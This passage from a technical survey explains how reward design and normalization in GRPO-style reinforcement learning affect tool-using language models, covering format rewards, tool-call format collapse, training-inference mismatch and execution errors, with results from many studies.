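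Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the functions the agent named and the correct ones on SWE-bench Verified, as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.5% before training, 24.3% after training on the location reward alone, and 26.4% after training on the location reward and C together. The number of successful tool calls rose during training and the total number held steady or rose, so the agent wasn't raising C by calling the tool only when it was sure to work. Changing the location reward's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 made little difference, with scores of 27.2% and 25.9% respectively.

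Locating functions more accurately led to few additional repairs. With the 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the overlap from 23.0% to 26.8%. When a separate program then wrote patches for the functions the agent had named, the share of resolved issues rose from 14.7% to 15.0%, or one or two more issues out of 500.

### Why a small weight need not have a small effect

Under GRPO, a format reward of 0.2 can have far more than a fifth of the influence of an answer reward of 1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation scales up even small differences in reward within the group.

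Take a group of eight rollouts with no correct answer. Six are well formed and get 0.2, and two are malformed and get 0. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the advantages are

(0.2 − 0.15)/0.087 = +0.58 and (0 − 0.15)/0.087 = −1.73

With a format weight of 1, the mean would be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, and the advantages would again be +0.58 and −1.73. The standard deviation and each reward's difference from the mean are both proportional to the weight, so the weight cancels when the difference is divided by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantages at a weight of 0.2 would be only +0.05 and −0.15.

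The weight matters again once the group contains a correct answer. In the table's second group, one of the six well-formed rollouts is correct and earns an extra reward of 1.

| Group and rollout | Advantage, format weight 0.2 | Advantage, format weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answer: well formed | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| No correct answer: malformed | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| One correct answer: correct, well formed | +2.57 | +1.88 |
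| One correct answer: wrong, well formed | −0.21 | +0.21 |
| One correct answer: malformed | −0.76 | −1.46 |

In the second group, a weight of 0.2 mainly reinforces the correct rollout, while a weight of 1 also makes well-formed wrong answers more probable. The influence of a small format reward therefore depends on how often groups contain no correct rollout. On hard tasks, where most groups contain none, the format reward alone can determine the direction of most updates.

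The same thing happens when every answer is right. Suppose eight rollouts in Zhou and colleagues' system are all correct, and the only difference is that one made a call that failed to execute. Its penalty of 0.03 becomes an advantage of −2.65. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes this problem for a reward that shrinks slightly with every token of reasoning. Tiny differences in length among correct rollouts produced advantages as large as those in groups with real failures, which diverted training from harder problems. Its solution was to drop the division. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which get much the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Some small differences are also accidental, caused for instance by a timeout on a busy machine. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the smaller the variance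 of a task's rewards, the more noise the division can add to the update.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation directly. Small Qwen3 models played ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and got a reward of 10 for finishing the task. They also got a second reward, weighted at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, for improving their predictions of what they would see next. In all three runs, the models ended up predicting almost perfectly but finishing 0% or 1% of their tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of runs without the prediction reward.

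Not every amplified term is dangerous. All of Wang's baseline runs included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, under the same division, and none of them collapsed. Wang's explanation is that a term does damage if it keeps varying within groups while it dominates the advantages. A format reward usually stops varying fairly soon, because once every rollout in a group is well formed, they all receive the same format reward and it no longer affects their advantages. Execution errors are less likely to disappear completely, since a model that attempts harder programs will keep making some. An execution penalty can therefore affect the advantages for longer in groups where every answer is wrong.

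Dynamic sampling would remove the problem groups if it filtered only on answer correctness. If it filters on total reward, a group of eight wrong answers with different format scores counts as mixed and stays in the batch.

### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) objects to adding the rewards together before computing advantages. Suppose each group has two rollouts, and each rollout can earn two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. In one group, the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first again earns neither but the second earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation), so the rollout that meets both requirements gets no more credit than the one that meets only one.

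Their method, GDPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them:

A = w₁ (R₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + w₂ (R₂ − μ₂)/σ₂

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward alone. A final step rescales all the advantages in the batch together. Before this step, the totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but the totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41.

A more important difference appears in larger groups. Suppose one of eight rollouts has the right answer in the wrong format, six are wrong but well formed, and one is wrong and malformed. With equal weights, the first seven each total 1, so GRPO gives the correct rollout the same advantage as the six wrong ones, +0.38. GDPO gives the correct rollout +0.91 and the well-formed wrong ones +0.20, because fewer rollouts in this group were correct than well formed.

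GDPO also lets the weights control how much each reward counts again, because it applies them after the division. In the group with no correct answer, a format weight of 0.2 gives advantages of +0.12 and −0.35 before the batch rescaling, a fifth of what a weight of 1 would give. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends the method by moving weight away from rewards that the model already earns reliably.

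Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Qian and colleagues' function-calling data and rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method, for 100 steps with four rollouts per question. The table gives the averages on the same leaderboard.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by σ | 29.3% | 0% |
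| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though with the 3-billion-parameter model it led by only 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The accuracies are well below those Qian and colleagues reported, partly because Liu and colleagues average the test categories differently, so comparisons between the two papers mean little.

In the run without the division, the models lost the required format completely, yet their accuracy was within a point of ordinary GRPO's. The format reward covers the whole layout of the response, including the reasoning field, and a model can evidently make many correct calls without that layout. A rise in this format score is therefore poor evidence of better tool use.

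That result also complicates the advice to drop the division. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports faster improvement without it, but for a graded measure of quality, in which the size of a difference is meaningful. In the function-calling reward, correctness spans six points and format only one. Without the division, those ranges are not rescaled, and the format reward may have been too small to have much effect next to correctness. Removing the division therefore requires choosing the weights more carefully.

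### Fewer crashes without more correct programs

Liu and colleagues also tested a reward for code that runs. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small relative of DeepSeek-R1, on 24,000 programming problems. These models submit a program as their answer and don't call an interpreter while working. The first reward was the share of test cases that the program passed, and the second paid for staying within a length limit, but only if the program passed every test. Some runs added a third reward of 1 for any program that compiled and ran without an error. Averaged over the four benchmarks in the paper, the results were:

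| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Test cases passed | Programs ending in an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 19.6% |
| GRPO with the error-free reward | 61.9% | 14.2% |
| GDPO with the error-free reward | 62.0% | 12.8% |

The third reward, which targeted execution errors, cut the remaining errors by about a third. The share of test cases passed rose by one point under GRPO and fell by 1.4 points under GDPO, so most of the additional programs that ran still didn't work. Errors had already fallen steeply without this reward, since a program that crashes rarely passes its tests.

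Li and colleagues' earlier experiment with an interpreter agent supports the same conclusion. In one variant of training their 1.5-billion-parameter model, they subtracted 0.5 from the reward of 1 or −1 if a response contained code that failed to run. The penalty did not improve accuracy. They suspect that it encouraged overly simple code, which is less likely to crash but also less likely to solve the problem.

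The advantages make that suspicion plausible. In the group of eight attempts at the counting problem, one rollout crashed, recovered and gave the right answer. The penalty lowers its reward to 0.5 and its advantage from +1.29 to +0.90, so the update still reinforces the crash. But if all eight answers are wrong and only one rollout crashed, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. Those seven may contain trivial code or none. The penalty therefore has its strongest effect on problems the model can't yet solve, where it may most need to try something ambitious. The penalty also had little room to help, because the share of code that ran was rising without it.

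### A format reward that stopped the model from acting

He, Qu and colleagues (2025) report in *FrameThinker* that a format reward harmed their agent, which answers questions about long videos. The agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL, starts with a few frames and can request more from any part of the video. It had learned the syntax of these requests from 2,392 examples before reinforcement learning began. When He and colleagues added a format reward about as large as the reward for a right answer, the number of requests fell rapidly early in training.

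They attribute this to the risk of making a request. An immediate answer, even a random guess, reliably earns the format reward, but a request may contain a format error, in which case the rollout earns nothing. Suppose a guess is right 30% of the time and an answer after a closer look is right 45% of the time, but 20% of requests contain an error. Without a format reward, looking earns 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 on average, more than the 0.30 for guessing. With a format reward of 1, guessing earns 1.30 on average, more than the 0.8 × 1.45 = 1.16 for looking.

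With these invented numbers, any format reward above 0.3 makes guessing the better choice. If the error rate fell below about 10%, looking would be the better choice again, even with a format reward of 1. But a model that has stopped making requests gets little practice at making them correctly. He and colleagues removed the format reward. The system already ended any rollout with an invalid request, so such a rollout could not earn the reward for a right answer.

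When the model received a bonus reward for every request, it repeated the same simple request in a loop or made several in one turn, and its reasoning turned into meaningless text.

### Paying for form only when the answer is right

The collapse stopped when He and colleagues paid the bonus only in rollouts with a correct answer. Liu and colleagues give the general form of this remedy, in which an easy reward counts only if a harder one reaches a threshold t:

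R_easy counts as it is if R_hard ≥ t, and as 0 otherwise

For a format reward, this means that a wrong answer earns nothing for being well formed. If a group has no correct answers, all its rewards and advantages are zero, so a small format weight can no longer have the effect of a large one there. Small differences between correct rollouts are still amplified, but this pushes the model toward tidier correct answers.

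Liu and colleagues tested this idea with response length, a target that is also much easier to meet than correctness. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little. Giving the length reward only when the answer was right raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. However, the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% and ran over the limit 85.6% of the time, so only GDPO with the conditional reward made responses both shorter and more accurate.

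Zhou and colleagues apply a similar condition to the number of tool calls. In each group, their system finds the correct rollout with the fewest calls and reduces the answer and format rewards of rollouts that used more. Wrong rollouts earn no answer reward, so the penalty mainly affects correct ones. With Qwen3.5-4B, this term raised accuracy from 77.0% to 81.2% on one benchmark of scientific claims and from 73.5% to 78.6% on another, while calls per question fell from 1.05 to 0.74. Kang and colleagues' penalty on tool use, by contrast, lowered accuracy by about six points. The tasks differ, but a likely reason for the contrasting results is that Zhou and colleagues penalize extra calls only when another rollout in the group has succeeded with fewer.

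Giving a bonus only for correct answers does not fix a badly chosen bonus. He et al. found that some rewarded requests were pointless. The model would decide on one part of the video in its reasoning and then ask for another, and sometimes it still answered correctly. They added a rule-based check that gives such rollouts zero. A bonus that grew with the number of turns made training collapse even when they gave it only for correct answers.

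When the format reward is given only for correct answers, a model that almost never answers correctly gets almost no feedback on format either. It may need a cold start or an unconditional format reward to begin learning.

### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

The setups differ most clearly in whether the model can collect the extra reward by avoiding the hard part of the task. The video agent could, by answering without asking for frames. In Qian and colleagues' task, the tool call is usually the answer itself, so a model that skips a necessary call can lose up to six times as much correctness reward as it can earn for format. RepoNavigator can't read most of the relevant code without its tool. Its calls are also less risky because the system lets the model generate only valid JSON, which leaves wrong symbols as the main source of failure.

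The model's starting point also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced the required format in under 5% of its responses before training, so it had a lot to learn. The video agent had already been trained on its syntax, and Li and colleagues' model was learning to write working code from the answer reward alone.

Finally, the extra reward has to measure something the task requires. A successful jump in RepoNavigator lets the agent see code it could not otherwise see. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between successful calls and correct locations during training, but any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. Their comparison with and without the tool term is better evidence, though the difference is about two points for one 7-billion-parameter model. Running without an error is a weaker sign of progress than a successful jump, as Liu and colleagues'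 coding experiment showed.

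## How tool-call format is learned and how it breaks down

A model can learn from a prompt, examples or reward to write tool calls in the format a parser requires. It can also stop using that format during reinforcement learning, sometimes within 50 training steps.

### What a valid call consists of

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a guide to training agents, shows a call that sends 2+2 to a calculator, tokenized with Qwen2.5's vocabulary. Of its 21 tokens, 18 hold the JSON and its line breaks. The other three are control tokens, vocabulary entries that only mark structure. One opens the call, one closes it, and one ends the model's turn. If the model produces the end-of-turn token right after the opening tag, the turn ends with an empty call.

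The JSON between the tags has to parse and fit the tool's schema, which declares the tool's name, its argument names and the type of each value. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows a call that failed because the model wrote `PerPage` for an argument named `perPage`. It also shows three calls that fit the schema but were still wrong because some argument values did not match the answer key.

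The tags differ between model families. Each model comes with a chat template, a small program that combines the messages and tool descriptions into one text and adds the control tokens.

### Learning the format from a prompt, examples or reward

Most instruction-tuned models have already seen tool calls in training, so a prompt that lists the tools may be enough to get correctly formatted calls. How often this works varies widely by model. On the Berkeley leaderboard, *XGrammar-2* (2026) found that 22% of calls from Llama-3.2-1B satisfied the schema, compared with 67% from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and 52% from the 70-billion-parameter version.

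Base models have had no such training, but they can already write code. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models without a chat template, because its control tokens would have been unfamiliar to the models. The models wrote Python in fenced code blocks, and the system returned the output after the words "Code Execution Result:".

A cold start teaches the format by imitation. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) used 5,000 example rollouts to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by sending four kinds of query to Freebase, a database of linked facts. Afterwards the model could write calls but apparently could not stop writing them. It made an average of 4.96 calls per question, out of five allowed, and got 0.1% of the answers exactly right. Reinforcement learning that rewarded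 only the final answer then destroyed the format, and the model produced no valid outputs on 3,531 test questions. Sun and Kazakov attribute this to too few rollouts earning any reward before the outputs became nearly identical.

A model can also learn unintended conventions from its training environment. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, a model's score on requests that need two calls in one message fell from 69.5% to 0.5%. The calls still parsed, but the model wrote only one, waited for the result, and wrote the missing call on its next turn in 95 of 96 cases examined. The model had learned to make one call per turn because its training environment always returned a result after each call. Its score on multi-turn tasks in the same benchmark rose from 34% to 58%.

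A single control token can also determine whether the model makes a call. In *CacheRL* (2026), 42% of training rollouts contained no call in their first step, mostly because the model ended its turn too soon, after a median of 39 tokens. Successful calls took a median of 134 tokens. Requiring at least 150 tokens in the first step reduced the share without a call to 13%, but requiring this in every step made the model chain too many calls.

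### Forcing the syntax with a grammar

Developers can also guarantee valid syntax without any training. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program compiles the schema into rules and, before each token is generated, sets the probability of any token that would break them to zero. With this technique, the model that wrote `PerPage` would have had to write `perPage`. RepoNavigator, the agent from the previous section, used grammar-constrained decoding.

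*XGrammar-2* compares four Llama models with and without the grammar. With it, every call satisfied the schema.

| Model | Valid, no grammar | Correct, no grammar | Correct, with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.1% | 6.1% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% | 33.1% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 59.5% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.9% | 45.6% | 86.4% |

These gains are large, but the grammar did not make the models choose better. Of the 70-billion-parameter model's valid calls, 88% were correct without the grammar (45.6 out of 51.9) and 86% with it. For the smallest model, the shares were 28% and 33%. The grammar mostly fixes calls that had the right content in the wrong form. Consistent with this, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that where Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, adding the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points.

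A grammar helps least when the model should not call any tool. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) describes a system that always calls a tool, so it sends a legal question to a weather service. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), restricting the output to a list of allowed names raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at choosing a tool from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. On another, which includes requests that no tool fits, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's reliability from 83.6% to 60.9%. The list contained an entry for "none", but the restriction probably still pushed the model toward naming a tool. A grammar written for another purpose can instead prevent tool calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that a model cannot open a call when the JSON schema a developer imposes on its response has no place for the tool-call tags.

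Training can also improve the content. *STAGE* (2026) studied a related task, filling in JSON records from a text, with Qwen3-4B. Training raised the share of exactly correct records by 36 points and the accuracy of individual values by 22 points. Adding a grammar to the trained model did not change the share of exactly correct records, and it lowered the accuracy of individual values by two points.

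### A collapse from working calls to empty ones

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, found that two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, lost the tool-call format during training. They used BFCL-V3, the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, where a model has to complete several requests in one conversation, such as pricing a flight, booking it and fetching the invoice. It has four kinds of task: ordinary tasks, tasks missing a necessary tool, tasks missing necessary information, and tasks with a very long context. They trained the models on 300 questions, 100 from each of the first three kinds, and tested them on the rest.

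The reward was 1 if the calls left the simulated environment in the right state and matched the required sequence, and 0 otherwise. There was no separate reward for format. The untrained Qwen2.5 model succeeded 3.5% of the time. If that rate held for every task, about three in four groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Hao and colleagues sorted the outputs into four states:

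- **Healthy tool call:** the tags match, the JSON fits the schema, and no stray markers appear inside.
- **Healthy response:** ordinary text with no tool tags, properly ended.
- **Text pollution:** fragments of tool tags appear in ordinary text, a closing tag is missing, or an end-of-turn marker sits inside a call.
- **Collapsed:** the output is an opening tag followed at once by the end-of-turn marker, or the end-of-turn marker alone.

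Early in training, the Qwen2.5 model kept its tool calls separate from its ordinary text. Then tag fragments appeared in the text, and eventually almost all of its output was empty tool calls. Hao and colleagues conclude that training had made a few control tokens far too probable.

They also tried several ways of adding correct examples. The table gives average scores over the four kinds of task.

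| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 1.5% |
| GRPO, one correct solution placed in each group | 1.5% | 0% |
| GRPO, hints in some prompts | 0% | 0.75% |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 16.75% | 20% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25% | 0% |
| GRPO alternating with correct solutions | 20% | 23.25% |
| The same, plus written reflections | 25.75% | 19.5% |

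The last two methods interleave GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. After a round of GRPO, the program collects the tasks on which every rollout failed and fine-tunes the model on their correct solutions before the next round. GPT-5 mini wrote the reflections, which analyze the model's mistakes, so the 25.75% score is partly due to a much stronger model. Interleaving without reflections beat supervised fine-tuning alone by only about three points for either model, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the examples. The scores come from the final checkpoint, so a model that did well for 200 steps and then collapsed scores zero.

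### Whether the ability survives

Hao and colleagues argue that the collapsed model could still use tools and that the damaged format hid this ability. As evidence, they tested the Qwen2.5 model on ACEBench, a different benchmark with unfamiliar tools, once with Qwen's own call format, which the model had used in training, and once with a format it had not used in training.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Trained call format | Unfamiliar call format |
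|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 24.75% |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 24.1% | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 6.5% | 0% |
| GRPO alternating with correct solutions | 21.6% | 8.75% |
| The same, plus written reflections | 25.8% | 12.0% |

In the second row, the model scored zero in one format but came within about a point of the untrained model in the other. Training had therefore broken its ability to make tool calls that begin with one particular tag, but not its ability to pick a tool and fill in the arguments.

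The inference holds only for single calls, and it rests on one model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the unfamiliar format, every model, including the untrained one, scored zero on ACEBench's multi-turn tasks, so the averages in that column come entirely from simpler tasks. The training was meant to improve multi-turn tool use, but because the untrained model already scored zero, these results can't show whether that ability survived. There is also no sign that GRPO taught the model something that the collapse then hid, since 24.75% is slightly below its starting score.

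The collapse Sun and Kazakov report looks less benign. In one of their runs, the share of exactly right answers fell from 39.5% to 0 between steps 250 and 300. A more lenient measure, which accepts any output that contains the right answer, fell from 46.1% to 12.1%, so some right answers survived in the wrong form but most were lost. The model had also cut its calls from three per question to one, so it was retrieving less. These results don't refute Hao and colleagues, because they measure only what the model produced in its damaged format, not what it might have done in another. But they do show that much of the useful output can be lost when the format collapses. A more direct test would use a grammar to force a collapsed model past the opening tag and check whether it fills in the right call.

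Supervised fine-tuning failed in the opposite way. The fine-tuned model did tolerably well in the format it was trained on but scored zero in the other, where the untrained model had scored 26%. It had apparently learned to call tools in only one syntax and could no longer follow a prompt that specified another. Interleaving reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The gains on BFCL-V3 did not carry over to ACEBench, where none of the trained models beat the untrained one in either format.

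### Unfamiliar output and sudden large updates

Low reward alone does not explain why a model that scores 3.5% would end up writing empty calls. Xue and colleagues offer one explanation, based on training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a Python interpreter. Training went smoothly when each rollout could contain only one block of code, but when rollouts could contain several, the size of the updates spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed.

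One explanation for the breakdown is that the interpreter's printed results and error messages often look unlike the text the model was trained on. Masking keeps those tokens out of the update, but the model still has to continue from them, and its predictions become less certain. It then samples more improbable tokens, which become part of the context for the next turn and make its predictions less certain still. In one reported example, the fourth turn was gibberish.

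Improbable tokens can produce very large updates. The size of a token's contribution includes the factor

√(1 − 2P(c) + Σⱼ P(j)²)

where P(c) is the probability of the token that the model sampled and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. If it samples the likely one, the factor is 0.014. If it samples the unlikely one, the factor is 1.40, a hundred times as large.

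GRPO's clipping does not always help, because it sets no upper limit on a token's probability ratio when the rollout has a negative advantage. If the model sampled a token with probability 0.001 and other updates from the same batch raise that probability to 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the token's contribution to the loss is multiplied by 10.

Xue and colleagues' remedy is to leave any rollout with a void turn out of the update. They call a turn void if it contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, often because the model ended it too early. The table gives the best score within 1,000 updates for the alternatives to this filter.

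| Multi-turn training of Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Mask tokens with very low probability | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Mask tokens with very high ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the rollout | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Drop rollouts with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |

Training the same model without any tool reached 22.1% on AIME 2024, so the unfiltered agent was no better off for having Python.

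The filter clearly works, but it's less clear why. If improbable tokens were the whole problem, masking them directly should have helped more than it did. Xue and colleagues reply that the masking thresholds are hard to tune and that masking doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. Penalizing good early turns for a late failure pushes the model away from using several turns at all. Dropping the rollout removes both problems at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

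Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) supports the claim about unfamiliar tool output. In small-scale runs, extreme probability ratios became more common only in text that followed a tool's output, while average reward, loss and KL divergence looked stable. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed this increase.

### When training discourages calls in general

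*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) focuses on the advantages assigned to tool calls. It reports that when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics with a tool, its accuracy rose, then fell below that of a reference without tools. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran.

They used a common variant of GRPO that counts each rollout's reward once per turn when it computes the group's average. They prove that, in a group with both correct and wrong rollouts, the sum of the advantages over all tool-call tokens is negative exactly when the wrong rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn. Suppose two correct rollouts each have two turns and one 40-token call, and two wrong ones each have four turns and three 40-token calls. The advantage is +1.41 for each correct rollout and −0.71 for each wrong one. The correct rollouts contribute 80 × 1.41 =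 +113 and the wrong ones 240 × −0.71 = −170, so the total is −57. The update therefore discourages tool calls, although half the rollouts used the tool successfully.

Wrong rollouts tend to have more calls because a model usually tries again after a call fails. Every retry in a wrong rollout adds tokens with a negative advantage, even if the retry runs. Averaging the update over all tokens makes this worse because long rollouts then count for more. In 73.6% of batches, that weighting alone turned the net push from positive to negative.

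A negative update makes the sampled calls less probable without favoring any particular replacement, so the lost probability may go to malformed calls. This would fit the empty calls that Hao and colleagues saw, but the connection is a conjecture.

The paper's method, TACA, raises the advantages of tool-call tokens until their average within each group is at least zero. It also compares the rewards of rollouts with and without tools and adjusts the token that opens a call accordingly. Finally, it stores calls from correct rollouts and keeps training the model to reproduce them. With TACA, average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks was 4.61 points higher than with the GRPO variant for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.61 points higher for the 3-billion-parameter model.

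### When the sampling and training programs disagree

Another cause is that training systems usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both programs load the same parameters, but they round and add numbers differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a sentence written by Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the rollout program's most probable token was "that", while the training program's was a colon with line breaks.

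The same paper tests whether such differences matter by building a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match the trainer's. With ordinary sampling software, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B began to decline after step 280 on mathematics problems without tools. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching software, it kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. That experiment used a simpler update rule than GRPO, but a smaller model trained with GRPO also collapsed with the ordinary software and stayed stable with the matching software.

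In four runs, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools over several turns. All four failed with exploding updates. The usual fixes did not help, and the researchers traced the failures to the gap between the two programs.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show which tokens suffer most. If k is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the sampler's, then

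k − 1 = (1 − p)(e^ε − 1)

where p is the trainer's probability and ε measures the disagreement between the programs (as a difference in log-odds). With ε = 1, a token at p = 0.99 has a ratio of 1.02, while one at p = 0.1 has a ratio of 2.55. The same disagreement therefore distorts improbable tokens far more, and improbable tokens are what Xue and colleagues find after tool output. The two explanations may describe one process. The disagreement is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks the two programs use.

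Common corrections multiply each token's update by k and cap the result, or skip tokens whose ratio is extreme. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch also depends on the state of the model and that smaller updates suppress it. Numerical errors may not be the only cause of collapse, however. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) observes that the reward often declines for some time before the collapse, and interprets this as a sign of a deeper fault in the optimization.

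Tool calls add a larger mismatch. To run a call, the program converts the model's tokens to text and parses it. Many training loops store the parsed message and later convert the whole conversation back into tokens, which may not match the originals. For example, a model can write "hello" as two tokens, "he" and "llo", where the tokenizer would produce one. The spaces in the JSON and the order of arguments can also change. The update then adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model never sampled, and no crash reveals the error. According to Hugging Face, the fix is to keep the sampled tokens and never convert them back from text. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, builds this into its server, and *AT²PO* (2026) reports that the same change removed a key source of instability in training Qwen3-4B.

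Templates can cause the same trouble. Hugging Face tested 19 model families to see whether adding a tool result changes the earlier text, and it did only for Qwen3. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before the latest call, then deletes the block once the result arrives. *What Broke & Why* warns of a similar fault in the template of QwQ-32B, another Qwen model.

An inconsistency of this kind may have affected part of Hao and colleagues' experiment. They attribute the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B after supervised fine-tuning to an empty reasoning block that was present during reinforcement learning but missing from the fine-tuning examples. A faulty template can't explain every collapse, though, because the Qwen2.5 model also collapsed under GRPO, and Qwen2.5's template passed the Hugging Face check.

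### Holding the format in place

Sun and Kazakov found that a stronger KL penalty delays the breakdown. In a run that rewarded varied and productive queries, the model was putting query tags in its reasoning by step 150, and by step 200 its calls no longer parsed. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.05 to 0.25 kept training stable beyond step 400, though in further tests a higher coefficient did not always improve stability. Hao and colleagues used a much smaller coefficient, 0.0001. A reward based only on the final answer protects the call format only indirectly. The usual argument for dropping the penalty, that a verifier stays reliable as the model drifts, overlooks this.

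Cold starts are popular but do not reliably protect the format. One prevented collapse in Hao and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model but not in their Qwen3 model. Sun and Kazakov had more success with examples from the agent itself. They collected 14,082 rollouts with valid format, productive queries and correct answers from a partly trained model, fine-tuned the original model on them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. The resulting model's answers matched exactly on 40.0% of questions, and training remained stable for all 500 steps. Three repetitions gave nearly the same score.

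Larger models with richer rewards may need less protection. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks involving calendars, databases and similar services. After training, its calls failed less often, and it got the arguments right on the first attempt more often. The share of tasks on which it met at least three quarters of the requirements rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. But the reward came from another language model, so this was not strictly RLVR. That model checked each requirement separately, so few groups would have lacked a learning signal.

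Xue and colleagues object to cold starts for a different reason, arguing that imitation narrows the ways a model solves problems. ReTool, which used a cold start, scored 67.0% on AIME 2024 at 32 billion parameters, compared with 59.9% for their model, and the two were level on AIME 2025. Their model corrected an error in 38.0% of its correct solutions, compared with 25.8% for ReTool. However, the two projects started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so the cold start may not explain these differences.

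## Whether the code runs: execution errors before, during and after training

Once the parser accepts a call, the sandbox still has to run the code, and that can fail too. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter mathematics agent whose software tells the model what became of each call. For the earlier problem of counting integers, the outcomes could look like this:

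| Outcome | Example | What the model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | The JSON lacks its last brace | The parser's error message |
| Crashed | The code uses a variable it never defined | Python's error message |
| Timed out | A loop never ends | A notice that time ran out |
| Ran | The code counts the integers | 114 |

The execution rate, which leaves out rejected calls, depends on the sandbox as well as the model. *CoRT* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) keeps variables and functions available between calls, partly to reduce errors. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires a complete script for every call and stops any script still running after 60 seconds. Execution rates from different projects are therefore hard to compare.

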